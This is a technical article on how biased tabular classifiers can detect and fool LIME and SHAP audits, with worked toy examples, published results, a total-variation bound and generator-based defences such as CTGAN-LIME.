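# Defending LIME and SHAP audits of tabular models by restricting the rows they query

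## How LIME and SHAP query a tabular model

LIME and SHAP are two popular methods for explaining a single decision of a machine-learning model. Both start from one row of data, such as a loan application. They create many altered versions of that row, send them to the model, and use the outputs to estimate how much each feature (each column of the table) contributed to the decision. Because they need only outputs, they work on any model, which makes them attractive to an auditor who suspects discrimination but cannot read the code. Relying only on outputs also makes cheating possible. A scaffolded model produces biased outputs for rows it classifies as real and innocuous outputs for rows it classifies as the explainer's. Defences against such models change which rows the explainer sends or which outputs it keeps.

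*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes a model owner, such as a lender or court, that wants to deploy a biased proprietary classifier for decisions like parole, bail or credit. The owner must let customers and regulators submit rows and see the outputs, and they are unlikely to approve the model if they find the bias. A *query* is a row that an explainer constructs and sends to the model to see its output. The *sensitive feature* is the attribute, such as race or sex, whose influence the audit is meant to detect.

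The auditor needs a sample of real rows as well as access to the model's outputs. LIME's documentation lists training data as a required input, and SHAP's specifies a "background dataset". If the lender supplies these rows, it has some influence over the audit. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, want authorities to legally require access to the training data of sensitive models.

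### A lender with three columns

A toy lender's table has three binary features: $G$, membership of a protected group; $D$, the applicant's district; and $U$, a fair coin flip independent of the other two. $G$ and $D$ agree in 90% of applications. Both are 1 in 45%, both are 0 in 45%, and each of the two mixed combinations makes up 5%. $D$ is therefore a proxy for $G$, meaning that it is correlated strongly enough with the sensitive feature to stand in for it.

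The lender's model is openly biased. It returns the value of $G$ and ignores everything else. An output of 1 means "refuse", so the model refuses every member of the group and no one else. The auditor wants to know why the model refused the application $(G, D, U) = (1, 1, 1)$.

### Tabular LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the idea that a complicated model may look roughly like a straight line close to any one row $x$, even if it looks nothing like one overall. LIME therefore fits a simple model $g$ to the outputs of the black box $f$, and gives the queries near $x$ more say:

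$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ is a query, $z'$ is a simplified version of it that the linear model takes as input, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated explanations. The proximity kernel $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ is a weight that decreases as the distance $D$ between the query and the explained row $x$ grows. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight decreases.

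That is the general recipe, for text and images as well as tables. With the default settings, the library does the following to a table with $M$ features:

1. It cuts every numeric column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. Categorical columns keep their values.
2. It draws 5,000 rows, the first of which is the explained row itself. It draws each column separately, with the frequencies found in the training data, and then picks a number inside each drawn bin so that the model receives an ordinary-looking row.
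3. It recodes each query as a string of ones and zeros: 1 where the value or bin matches the explained row, 0 where it does not. The distance between the strings gives the weight, with a default width of $\sigma = 0.75\sqrt{M}$.
4. It fits a weighted ridge regression (a linear fit with a mild penalty on large coefficients) to the model's outputs, on at most ten features. The coefficients are the explanation.

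Papers disagree about where these samples lie. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja write that LIME adds Gaussian noise to each feature of the explained row, which would put the queries in a cloud around it. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, write that LIME samples from a global distribution. The documentation settles this in favour of the second description. An option named `sample_around_instance` is off by default, and with it off the normal distribution for numeric features centres on the mean of the data. (The same LIME documentation elsewhere speaks of "randomly perturbing features from the instance", which may be where the confusion comes from.)

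In a published copy of the LIME source code, the `sample_around_instance` setting takes effect only when the user has turned the bins off. With the bins on, LIME draws values from each column's overall frequencies instead of from a normal distribution. An auditor who wants queries near the explained row therefore has to turn the bins off and `sample_around_instance` on.

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) also observes that binning produces samples more like a global neighbourhood than a local one, and adds that the proximity weights counterbalance this. With the default width they do so only weakly, so a default tabular LIME explanation is only loosely local. The library takes the square root of the kernel above, which gives $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$. After step 3, the squared distance $d^2$ is the number $k$ of features on which the query differs from the explained row, so the default width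 gives a weight of $\exp(-k/1.125M)$. A query that differs from the explained row on every feature has $k=M$ and still has a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for an exact copy.

For the toy lender, LIME draws $G$, $D$ and $U$ as three independent coin tosses. The eight possible queries have weights of 1, 0.74, 0.55 or 0.41, depending on whether they differ from $(1,1,1)$ in zero, one, two or three places. The model returns $G$, so the linear function $1\cdot G+0\cdot D+0\cdot U$ reproduces all eight outputs exactly. The weights don't affect the result, because an exact fit is the best fit under any positive weights. Apart from very slight shrinkage due to the ridge penalty, LIME gives $G$ the coefficient 1 and the other two 0, which reveals the bias.

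LIME's result depends on how the model behaves on the sampled rows, and real applicants affect it only through the column frequencies. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves more generally that, with enough samples, the coefficients converge to explicit formulas involving the algorithm's parameters and certain expectations of the model's output, taken over LIME's own queries.

Slack and colleagues ran LIME without the bins, so their numbers come from the Gaussian version. According to the documentation, LIME treats every column as continuous unless the user declares it categorical, so in this set-up a race column coded 0 and 1 can reach the model as 0.37. In one of their examples, which used a COMPAS row and a model that uses only race, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 and the other features 0. The coefficient reveals the bias but does not measure the size of race's effect,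 because race completely determines this model's output. The number probably reflects only the slope of a straight line fitted to a 0/1 step over standard Gaussian samples, which is about 0.4.

### KernelSHAP

SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output, and divides it fairly among the features. It uses the Shapley value, a standard solution in cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply it with features as the players.

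This requires a payoff for every coalition, meaning every subset $S$ of the features. The payoff is the output one would expect if only the values in $S$ were known:

$$v(S,x)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X^*_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The features in $S$ keep their values from the explained row $x$. The remaining features, $\bar S$, take values $X^*$ from elsewhere, and $v$ averages over these values. Most models cannot accept a row with missing values, so the SHAP software, according to its documentation, simulates a missing feature by filling in values from the background dataset, whose rows are the *reference rows*. With $L$ reference rows, the explainer builds $L$ queries for each coalition and averages the outputs.

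Each query is thus a *spliced row*, which takes some values from the explained row and the others from a reference row. The result can be unrealistic even when both source rows are real. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja give the example of a table of house sizes and prices. To explain a large house while treating its price as unknown, SHAP substitutes prices from the reference rows, many of which describe small houses, so the model receives large houses at low prices.

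Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values through a conditional expectation, in which the unknown features depend on the known ones. They openly approximate this expectation by splicing, which assumes that the features are independent. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues call the resulting values marginal Shapley values, as opposed to conditional ones.

Given $v$, the attribution to feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\},x)-v(S,x)\bigr]$$

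where $F$ is the set of all $M$ features. The fraction is easier to understand than to look at. Suppose one reveals the features of $x$ one at a time, in random order. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average jump in the expected output at the moment when $i$ is revealed.

This also shows why the attributions add up. Before any feature is known, $v(\varnothing,x)$ is the model's average output over the reference rows. Once all of them are known, $v(F,x)$ is $f(x)$, the actual prediction. Along any one ordering the jumps form a chain from the first number to the second, and whatever lies between cancels. Every ordering has the same total, so the average over orderings has it too:

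$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i=f(x)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X^*)\bigr]$$

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. For an auditor, it means that SHAP values always depend on the choice of reference rows, because changing those rows changes the average prediction and therefore the gap that the values divide among the features.

The formula runs over $2^M$ coalitions, too many for a wide table. KernelSHAP, the version that treats the model as a black box, gets to the same numbers through a regression. It writes each coalition as a string $z'$ of ones (known) and zeros (unknown), takes $v$ as the target, and fits a linear function with weights

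$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of known features. Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights the coefficients are the Shapley values. The empty and the full coalition get infinite weight, which in practice means that the fit must pass through the average output and through $f(x)$ exactly. With seven features, a coalition of one or six known features weighs 1/7 and a coalition of three or four only 1/70. Distance plays no part in this. As Ghalebikesabi and colleagues point out, KernelSHAP counts a reference row that resembles the explained one no more than a reference row from the far end of the data.

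The number of queries per explanation is the number of coalitions times the number of reference rows. Slack and colleagues used ten reference rows, the centres of ten clusters that the k-means algorithm found in the data. For a table with seven features, using all 126 partial coalitions therefore takes 1,260 queries. For wider tables, the explainer has to sample coalitions. The RAPIDS documentation gives the KernelSHAP in its cuML library a default budget of $2M+2048$ model re-evaluations for $M$ features. With 100 features, that is 2,248, out of $2^{100}$ possible coalitions. Using cluster centres as reference rows reduces the number of queries, but each centre is an average of several rows, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja note that it need not be a valid row itself.

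### What the toy lender receives

For the application $(1,1,1)$, with reference rows that follow the real population, the eight coalitions work out as follows.

| Known features | What the model receives | $v(S,x)$ | Queries with $G\neq D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | an unaltered reference row | 0.5 | 10% |
| $U$ | $G$ and $D$ from the same reference row | 0.5 | 10% |
| $D$, or $D$ and $U$ | $D=1$, $G$ from a reference row | 0.5 | 50% |
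| $G$, or $G$ and $U$ | $G=1$, $D$ from a reference row | 1 | 50% |
| $G$ and $D$, or all three | $G=D=1$ | 1 | 0% |

Revealing $G$ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1 regardless of which other features are already known, so $\phi_G=0.5$. Revealing $D$ or $U$ never changes the expected output, so both get 0. The three values sum to 0.5, which is the difference between the prediction, 1, and the average prediction, 0.5.

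LIME reported 1 for the same feature of the same model. LIME's coefficient is how much the output changes when $G$ goes from 0 to 1, while SHAP's value is how far this applicant's $G$ moves the output from the average. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the conversion $\phi_i=w_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[x_i])$, where $w_i$ is the model's coefficient. Here that gives $1\times(1-0.5)=0.5$. Because magnitudes can't be compared between the two explainers, experiments mostly compare ranks. The *top-k detection rate* is the share of explanations that rank the sensitive feature among the $k$ most important. Slack and colleagues report the top three places, while Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja report only the first.

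The last column of the table shows how far the queries drift from real applications. This drift doesn't affect the openly biased model, which returns $G$ on plausible and implausible rows alike. In the population, $G$ and $D$ differ in 10% of rows. When a splice takes one of them from the application and the other from a reference row, they differ half the time, because the two values are then unrelated. Across all six partial coalitions, they differ in 35% of rows. LIME draws every column independently, so they differ in half of its rows, not counting the one copy of the explained row.

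A mismatch between $G$ and $D$ is uncommon but possible. Columns in real tables are more tightly linked, so the same procedures produce rows that could not exist. An *out-of-distribution row* is any row unlike those the real population produces, for example because its values do not occur together.

### The three datasets

Most experiments on this problem use the same three public tables, which Slack and colleagues chose and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja reused. The feature counts are those of Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, before they split categorical columns into several binary ones.

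| Dataset | Rows | Features | One row is | Sensitive feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 7 | a defendant in Broward County, Florida | race (51.4% African American) |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 25 | a loan applicant | gender (69% male) |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 100 | a US community | percentage of white residents |

COMPAS is a risk assessment that courts in some US states use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica journalists collected the data, which cover criminal history, time in jail and prison, and demographics. German Credit records bank accounts, loan history and personal details, and labels each customer as good or bad. Communities and Crime, unlike the other two, has only numeric features, and its sensitive feature is continuous, ranging from 2.68% to 99.63%. Many of its columns are shares of one population that must add up to 1, and independent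 draws and splices almost always break that rule.

The biased models in these experiments are one-line rules like the toy lender's, not models trained on lending or court decisions. On COMPAS, Slack and colleagues use a rule that predicts high risk if the defendant is African American and low risk otherwise. The rule doesn't use the datasets' labels, and the tables serve mainly as a supply of realistic rows. The right answer is unambiguous because the rule depends only on the sensitive feature. This also makes the test easy for a faithful explainer, since a real discriminatory model would probably mix the sensitive feature with a dozen legitimate ones.

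Both papers use 10% of each table for testing, or roughly 617 rows for COMPAS, 199 for Communities and Crime, and 100 for German Credit. A detection rate near 50% on German Credit therefore has a standard error of about five percentage points, so small differences between explainers on that table may be noise.

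## How a biased model hides from recognisable queries

A scaffolded model contains two decision rules and a way of choosing between them. One is the biased rule that the owner wants to use. The other bases its answers on a *decoy feature*, a harmless column unrelated to race or sex. A *detector*, which is a classifier that guesses whether a row is a real case or a query, decides which rule answers. Slack and colleagues write the combination as

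$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real row}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $f$ is the biased rule and $\psi$ the innocuous one. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja compare this to dieselgate, the scandal over cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut the exhaust properly only then.

The explainer still works as designed when this happens. LIME and SHAP summarise the outputs on their own queries, and may do so accurately, but those outputs come mostly from $\psi$, while applicants receive decisions from $f$.

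The deception depends on queries being easy to tell from real rows, as LIME's are. Slack and colleagues projected COMPAS rows and LIME's altered versions of them onto a plane, and the two groups were visibly different even in two dimensions.

### The toy lender's second model

Suppose the toy lender replaces its openly biased model with a scaffolded one. Group membership $G$ and district $D$ agree in 90% of real applications but in only half of LIME's queries, so a mismatch suggests that the row is a query. The new model returns $G$ when $G$ and $D$ agree, and otherwise returns the decoy feature $U$, a coin flip.

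The scaffolded model gives the same answer as the biased model on 95% of real applications. It returns the biased model's answer, $G$, on 90% of them. On the other 10% it returns $U$, which equals $G$ half the time by chance.

Here is SHAP's calculation for the application $(G,D,U)=(1,1,1)$, again with reference rows that follow the real population.

| Known features | $v$, openly biased model | $v$, scaffolded model |
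|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $U$ | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| $D$ | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| $G$ | 1 | 0.75 |
| $D$ and $U$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| $G$ and $U$ | 1 | 1 |
| $G$ and $D$, or all three | 1 | 1 |

In the row where only $D=1$ is known, half the reference rows supply $G=1$, which agrees with $D$, so the model returns 1. The other half supply $G=0$, so the model returns the reference row's coin, which is 1 half the time. The average output is $0.5+0.25=0.75$.

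To get the attribution for $G$, reveal the features in random order. With probability 1/3, $G$ comes first and raises the expected output by 0.25. With probability 1/6 it comes second after $D$, and again adds 0.25. With probability 1/6 it comes second after $U$, and adds 0.45. With probability 1/3 it comes last and adds nothing. So

$$\phi_G=\tfrac13(0.25)+\tfrac16(0.25)+\tfrac16(0.45)+\tfrac13(0)=0.2$$

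The same sum gives 0.2 for $D$ and 0.1 for $U$. For the openly biased model, the values were 0.5 for $G$ and 0 for both $D$ and $U$. The total is still 0.5, as local accuracy requires, but $G$ now ties with the district for the largest value, and the explanation attributes part of the refusal to the coin.

A linear fit over all eight combinations, which is roughly what LIME does, gives a worse result. The scaffolded rule is a majority vote of the three columns. It produces a refusal for three of the four combinations with $G=1$ and one of the four with $G=0$, so the coefficient of $G$ is $0.75-0.25=0.5$. $D$ and $U$ also get 0.5, because the vote counts all three columns equally. LIME's default weights lower the coefficients to about 0.49, but they remain equal. An auditor would conclude that the lender gives equal weight to group, district and a coin flip.

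### What Slack and colleagues measured

The scaffolded models in the published experiments concealed more than the toy lender can. Slack and colleagues gave each model either one decoy feature or two that acted jointly, and counted how often the sensitive feature no longer ranked first in explanations of held-out rows. They also measured fidelity, the share of held-out real rows on which the scaffolded model and the biased one agree.

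| | COMPAS | German Credit | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: first place lost, one decoy | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| SHAP: first place lost, one decoy | 84% | 85% | 100% |
| SHAP: first place lost, two decoys | 67% | not run | 71% |
| Fidelity of the models built against LIME | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fidelity of the models built against SHAP | 91% | 80% | 75% |

The scaffolded model hid its bias from LIME almost completely, and its owner gave up nothing to achieve this. In the COMPAS example where race had a coefficient of −0.42, the scaffolded model's coefficients were 0.0 for race and 0.42 for the decoy. When there were two decoys, they ranked as the top two features on nearly every row.

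In the same paper's SHAP results on COMPAS, race still ranked first in 16% of explanations with one decoy and 33% with two. These figures don't support the claim in the introduction that neither explainer flagged the sensitive feature as important on any test row. They should be enough to alarm a regulator who explains more than a handful of decisions.

The fidelity figures weaken the SHAP result further. On COMPAS and on Communities and Crime, the decoys are random columns, so the innocuous answer matches the biased one about half the time by chance. A fidelity of 75% therefore implies that the model, which hid its bias from SHAP on every test row, gave the innocuous answer on roughly half of the real communities.

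Carmichael and Scheirer repeated these measurements in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023) before testing a defence. Their models built to fool LIME matched the biased rule on at least 99% of real rows. Those built to fool SHAP matched it on 91–93% of rows in COMPAS and 83% in German Credit, close to the original figures, but on 97–99% in Communities and Crime, where Slack and colleagues reported 75%. The reason for that gap isn't clear. If the later figure is right, a model can hide from SHAP on wide numeric tables while following the biased rule much more closely than the original paper suggests.

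*Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (Saito, Capel and colleagues, 2020) tested standard LIME as the baseline for its own defence. LIME never ranked the sensitive feature first on any of the three datasets. On Communities and Crime, which has 100 features, it ranked the sensitive feature in the top 10 only 9.2% of the time. If the decoy always came first and the other features were ranked at random, the expected rate would be 9 in 99, or 9.1%, so LIME's ranking carried practically no information about the sensitive feature. On COMPAS, the top-3 rate was 42.7%, compared with 25% for the same random ranking of the nine features in their version of the dataset. Some trace of race therefore remained, though an auditor could easily overlook it.

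### How good the detector has to be

Slack and colleagues built detectors of varying quality on COMPAS and checked how often the explainers still ranked race first. They graded each detector by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of cases it catches. With a poor detector, both explainers ranked race first and the deception failed. Fooling LIME took a better detector than fooling SHAP, but LIME was fooled almost completely once the F1 score passed about 0.8. SHAP began to rank race first less often at a score of about 0.45, but the decline was gradual, and only a very accurate detector hid race entirely.

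In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) reran the COMPAS experiment and found the same two shapes, a sharp change for LIME above about 0.75 and a slow one for SHAP from about 0.5. They mostly reused the original code, so this confirms that the results reproduce but is weak evidence that they generalise.

The abrupt change for LIME probably comes from its sampling. By default, LIME draws nearly the same queries whichever row it explains. The linear fit over the toy lender's eight combinations is also the same for every applicant. Suppose a model returned $U$ on a random share $q$ of those queries and $G$ on the rest. The coefficients would be $1-q$ for $G$ and $q$ for $U$, so the ranking would flip for all applicants at once as $q$ passed $0.5$. A detection rate that counts how often $G$ ranks first would then drop from 100% to 0% over a small change in the detector.

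Chauhan and colleagues tried to exploit the difference by multiplying each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. On COMPAS the product stayed accurate up to an F1 score of about 0.75 and then declined more slowly than LIME alone. But they tested it only with detectors built for LIME or for SHAP, and they say a fair comparison would need one built for the combination.

The F1 thresholds don't transfer to other audits, because F1 depends on how many queries the test set contains for each real row and on which of the two is the positive class. The toy lender's detector, which flags every row where $G\neq D$, has an F1 score of 0.63 on an even mix of real rows and LIME queries if queries are the positive class, and 0.75 if real rows are. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's accuracy on real rows and its accuracy on queries, doesn't depend on the mix or the choice of positive class.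 Carmichael and Scheirer report a balanced accuracy of 0.99 for LIME on all three datasets for the scaffolded models in their experiments. For SHAP, they report 0.82 on COMPAS, 0.71 on German Credit and 0.85 on Communities and Crime.

### Why SHAP conceals less completely

SHAP's queries are harder to recognise than LIME's because SHAP splices real rows, which keeps some of their values together, while LIME alters every column separately.

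Local accuracy requires a row's SHAP values to add up to the difference between the model's prediction for that row and its average prediction. The row being explained is real, so the model normally gives it the biased prediction. Slack and colleagues note that when no single feature clearly accounts for the difference, SHAP tends to spread it over several features.

In the toy lender, an applicant whose coin comes up 0 can have the application $(1,1,0)$. This application is real and typical, so the model refuses it because of $G$. The difference to explain is again $1-0.5=0.5$, but the decoy now points towards approval and cannot account for a refusal. The attributions are 0.3 for $G$, 0.3 for $D$ and −0.1 for $U$. The decoy therefore hides the sensitive feature less well when its value disagrees with the biased decision, as it does for many applicants in a real table. Because this varies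 by row, race stops being the top-ranked feature on some rows earlier than on others as the detector improves, which is consistent with the gradual decline.

The way SHAP divides credit also helps to explain why two decoys worked less well than one. When the innocuous answer depends on both jointly, SHAP splits the credit between them. Each gets about half as much as a single decoy would, so any credit left on race can more easily rank above them.

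Neither explanation makes SHAP safe, because race was no longer the top-ranked feature on most COMPAS rows. In the example that Slack and colleagues print, SHAP still shows some influence of race after the deception, but much less than before.

### Changing the explainer's settings

Narrowing LIME's kernel, so that only queries close to the explained row count, did not prevent the deception in Slack and colleagues' tests. The deception worked equally well at widths from $0.15\sqrt{M}$ to $0.95\sqrt{M}$ (the default is $0.75\sqrt{M}$). Changing the distance measure made no difference either.

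The likely reason is that the kernel doesn't change the queries, only how much each answer counts in the fit after the model has responded. In these experiments, few of LIME's queries were near any particular defendant. Giving more weight to a nearby query doesn't help if the detector recognises it as easily as a distant one. An extremely narrow kernel leaves only the explained row, and LIME can't fit a slope to a single point.

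LIME does slightly better on the toy example. At $(1,1,1)$ the three features tie at any kernel width, because the majority vote and the weights both treat the columns alike. At $(1,1,0)$ a very narrow kernel does help. Changing either $G$ or $D$ turns the refusal into an approval, so their coefficients approach 1 while the coin's approaches 0. This works because the toy table is so small that some of the nearest queries are ordinary applications.

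Slack and colleagues varied the number of cluster centres that SHAP used as reference rows. They built the deception for ten centres, and it worked equally well when the audit used five or fifteen. Replacing the reference rows with zeros made it more effective, presumably because rows full of zeros are even easier to recognise.

Changing the explainer mattered more. Models built to deceive LIME failed to deceive SHAP, and models built to deceive SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Running both therefore gives an auditor some protection against an owner who prepared for only one, though an owner can prepare for both.

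### A limit on how many queries a model can deceive

All of this turns on how different the queries are from real rows, and there is a standard way to measure that. Let $P$ be the distribution of real rows and $Q$ the distribution of queries. For any set $A$ of rows, $P(A)$ is the share of real rows that fall in it and $Q(A)$ the share of queries. The *total variation distance* is the largest gap between these two shares that any set can produce:

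$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_{A}\,\bigl|Q(A)-P(A)\bigr|$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no rows in common.

Now let $A$ be the set of rows that a scaffolded model treats as queries. The gap for this particular set cannot exceed the largest gap, so $Q(A)-P(A)\le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, or

$$Q(A)\;\le\;P(A)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

The left side is the share of queries that get the innocuous answer. $P(A)$ is the share of real cases on which the owner must give up the biased rule to achieve this. The inequality holds for any detector because it does not depend on how the owner chose $A$.

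For the toy lender and LIME, only $G$ and $D$ matter, since $U$ is a fair coin in both distributions. Among real rows, the two combinations with $G=D$ have shares of 0.45 each and the two with $G\neq D$ have shares of 0.05 each. Among the queries, all four have shares of 0.25. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, or 0.4. The rows with $G\neq D$ make up 10% of real rows and 50% of queries, so the bound is $0.5\le 0.1+0.4$, which holds with equality. No detector could therefore flag more than half of LIME's queries without also flagging more than 10% of real rows.

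The lender does less well with SHAP. Two of the six partial coalitions take $G$ and $D$ from the same source row, so their queries, averaged over a representative sample of explained applications, look exactly like real ones. The other four mix the two sources. The distance is therefore two thirds of LIME's, about 0.27, and the lender answers 37% of queries deceptively.

The same quantity fixes how good a detector can be. Its accuracy on real rows is $1-P(A)$ and its accuracy on queries is $Q(A)$, so

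$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\tfrac12\bigl(1-P(A)+Q(A)\bigr)\;\le\;\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

The best possible detector reaches this bound, a result that *Mimic and Classify* (2018) lists as folklore. For the toy lender and LIME, the bound is $0.5+0.2=0.7$.

A detector's accuracy also sets a minimum for the total variation distance between an audit's queries and real rows. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) gives this minimum as the detector's accuracy on queries plus its accuracy on real rows, minus 1. The balanced accuracies of Carmichael and Scheirer therefore imply a distance of at least 0.98 for LIME, and for SHAP at least 0.64 on COMPAS and 0.42 on German Credit. With LIME, an owner could give deceptive answers to practically every query and still use the biased model on practically every real case, which the fidelity of 100% reflects.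 The true distances may be larger because a better detector might exist, and estimating them for a real table is a separate problem.

Within the bound, the owner can still hide the bias better by discriminating on fewer real rows. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja varied how certain a COMPAS detector had to be that a row was real before the model gave the biased answer. As they raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, the model discriminated on fewer real rows and the explainers ranked race first less often. Raising the threshold increased both $Q(A)$, the share of the explainer's queries that got the unbiased answer, and $P(A)$, the share of real rows that did.

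A defence that makes queries more realistic reduces the distance, and so limits how much more often any model can behave innocuously on queries than on applicants. At a distance of zero, a model can still deceive the auditor on some queries, but $Q(A)$ equals $P(A)$, so it behaves innocuously on applicants just as often. An informed attacker, whose detector was built for the defended explainer, can exploit more of the remaining distance than an uninformed one, whose detector was built for the standard explainer, but neither can exceed the bound.

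The bound does not apply directly to the explanation, though. The toy lender answered only half of LIME's queries deceptively, and that was enough to produce a three-way tie. How much a given share of deceptive answers distorts the ranking depends on the explainer and on which queries receive those answers.

It also concerns queries pooled over all the rows that the auditor explains, and those rows must be representative of the real population. Suppose an explainer sends the toy lender nothing but genuine applications, all of them with $G=D=1$. Every query is perfectly realistic, yet the distance is 0.55, because such rows make up all of the queries and only 45% of real applications. A lender that knew of this pattern could answer all of them innocently and keep discriminating among everyone else. (In this toy case, the only group members left to refuse would be the 5% of applicants with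 $G=1$ and $D=0$, but a real lender has many more kinds of applicant.)

The owner must not know in advance which rows the auditor will explain. A row in a wide table is often unique, so a model could recognise a known audit row by its exact values, and a cluster of near-copies around it almost as easily. The inequality would still hold, but the distance would be close to 1, so the inequality would rule nothing out. An auditor who explains rows from a file the lender supplied therefore loses most of the protection, however realistic the queries are.

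The bound assumes that the model judges each row on its own. Carmichael and Scheirer explicitly make the corresponding assumption that the owner doesn't know when the audit takes place and has only the information in the queries. Several thousand variations on one loan application, arriving within a minute from the same account, would reveal the audit even if every row looked real.

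## Sampling queries from a learned model of the data

The most direct way to make an explainer's queries to the black box harder to recognise is to draw them from a *generator*, a model that learns the joint distribution of a table's columns and produces new rows from it. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja object to the simpler option of querying with real rows close to the explained one, arguing that realistic tables are too sparse.

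### The toy lender and a perfect generator

Suppose the auditor of the toy lender has a generator that reproduces the population of applicants exactly, and fits a linear function to the scaffolded model's outputs on the generated rows, without proximity weights. Centre every column, so that $g$, $d$ and $u$ take the values $\pm\tfrac12$ and each has variance 0.25. $G$ and $D$ agree in 90% of rows and differ in 10%, so their covariance is $(0.9-0.1)\times 0.25=0.2$. The centred output equals $g$ where the two agree and $u$ where they differ. Its covariance is therefore $0.9\times0.25=0.225$ with $g$, the same with $d$, and $0.1\times0.25=0.025$ with $u$. The coefficients solve

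$$0.25\,w_G+0.2\,w_D=0.225,\qquad 0.2\,w_G+0.25\,w_D=0.225,\qquad 0.25\,w_U=0.025$$

which gives 0.5 for $G$, 0.5 for $D$ and 0.1 for $U$. Standard LIME gave all three about 0.5. The decoy has lost most of its weight, and the auditor can now see that the decision depends on group and district, not on a coin flip.

Group and district stay tied however well the queries are sampled, because "return $G$ when $G$ and $D$ agree, otherwise return $U$" is the same function as "return $D$ when $G$ and $D$ agree, otherwise return $U$". The lender wrote the rule with the group in mind, but an auditor cannot tell it from a rule about districts by looking at the outputs. An auditor who finds a harmless-looking column tied with the sensitive one should therefore check whether that column is a proxy for it.

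Building a new detector wouldn't help the lender either. The queries have the same distribution as real applications, so by the total variation bound any rule flags queries and applications equally often. In practice, generators only approximate the population, and the experiments below mostly measure how much an attacker can exploit the difference.

### How CTGAN-LIME works

Saito and colleagues state the aim of their sampler $g$ as an optimisation problem:

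$$\max_g\; c(g(x))\quad\text{subject to}\quad |x-g(x)|\le\delta$$

Here $c$ is the attacker's detector, which gives higher scores to rows that look real, and $\delta$ limits how far a query may lie from the explained row $x$. The auditor doesn't have this detector and instead uses a substitute from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random noise into rows, and the discriminator learns to score real rows above generated ones.

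The particular GAN is CTGAN, which Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN*, designed for tables that mix categories and numbers. Its generator takes a second input besides the noise, a *condition* that names a category the output row should have. CTGAN-LIME then explains a row in four steps:

1. It trains CTGAN on real rows.
2. It generates rows under a condition that lists all the categories of the explained row. This is meant to keep the queries near that row.
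3. It scores each generated row with the trained discriminator $d$ and discards those with $d(x)<\tau$, for some threshold $\tau$.
4. It fits a linear model to the black box's outputs on the remaining rows and reads the coefficients as the explanation.

None of these steps enforces the limit $\delta$. Only step 2 makes the queries local to the row being explained, and it affects numeric columns only indirectly, through their correlation with the categories. Communities and Crime has no categorical columns, so the condition is empty and the queries for every community come from the same distribution. Any locality on that table must come from LIME's proximity weights.

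Anyone reproducing the pruning has to choose their own $\tau$, because Saito and colleagues don't report theirs. The discriminator's score isn't a probability, so $\tau$ has no natural value. Pruning also needs a score for each row, but CTGAN's discriminator, as Xu and colleagues describe it, scores ten rows together.

### Can a fixed category receive a coefficient?

Step 2 causes a problem for categorical features such as race and gender. If the condition fixes the defendant's race in every query, the race column is constant, so a regression can't estimate its effect and would give it a coefficient of zero.

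All three columns of the toy table are categorical, so a generator that followed the condition $(1,1,1)$ perfectly would produce thousands of copies of the same application. The model would refuse them all, so every coefficient would be zero and the ranking would depend on how the software breaks ties.

Yet CTGAN-LIME ranks race first on nearly every COMPAS row in one of its tests, so race presumably varies among the queries. Saito and colleagues do not explain how this happens. It probably happens because CTGAN-LIME uses a kind of condition that the generator was never given in training. Each training condition names one category of one column. For the toy table, with two slots per column, the condition $D=1$ is the string 00 01 00. CTGAN-LIME instead fills in all the columns at once, as 01 01 01.

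Xu and colleagues note that nothing in the generator's forward pass prevents it from producing a different category from the one in the condition, so they rely on a penalty in the training loss to teach it to copy that category. The penalty teaches it to copy one named category, not a whole row of them. The condition therefore probably makes the specified race more likely without guaranteeing it, which leaves some queries with the other race. The experiment may instead have treated race, coded as 0 and 1, as a number, in which case the condition would not cover it.

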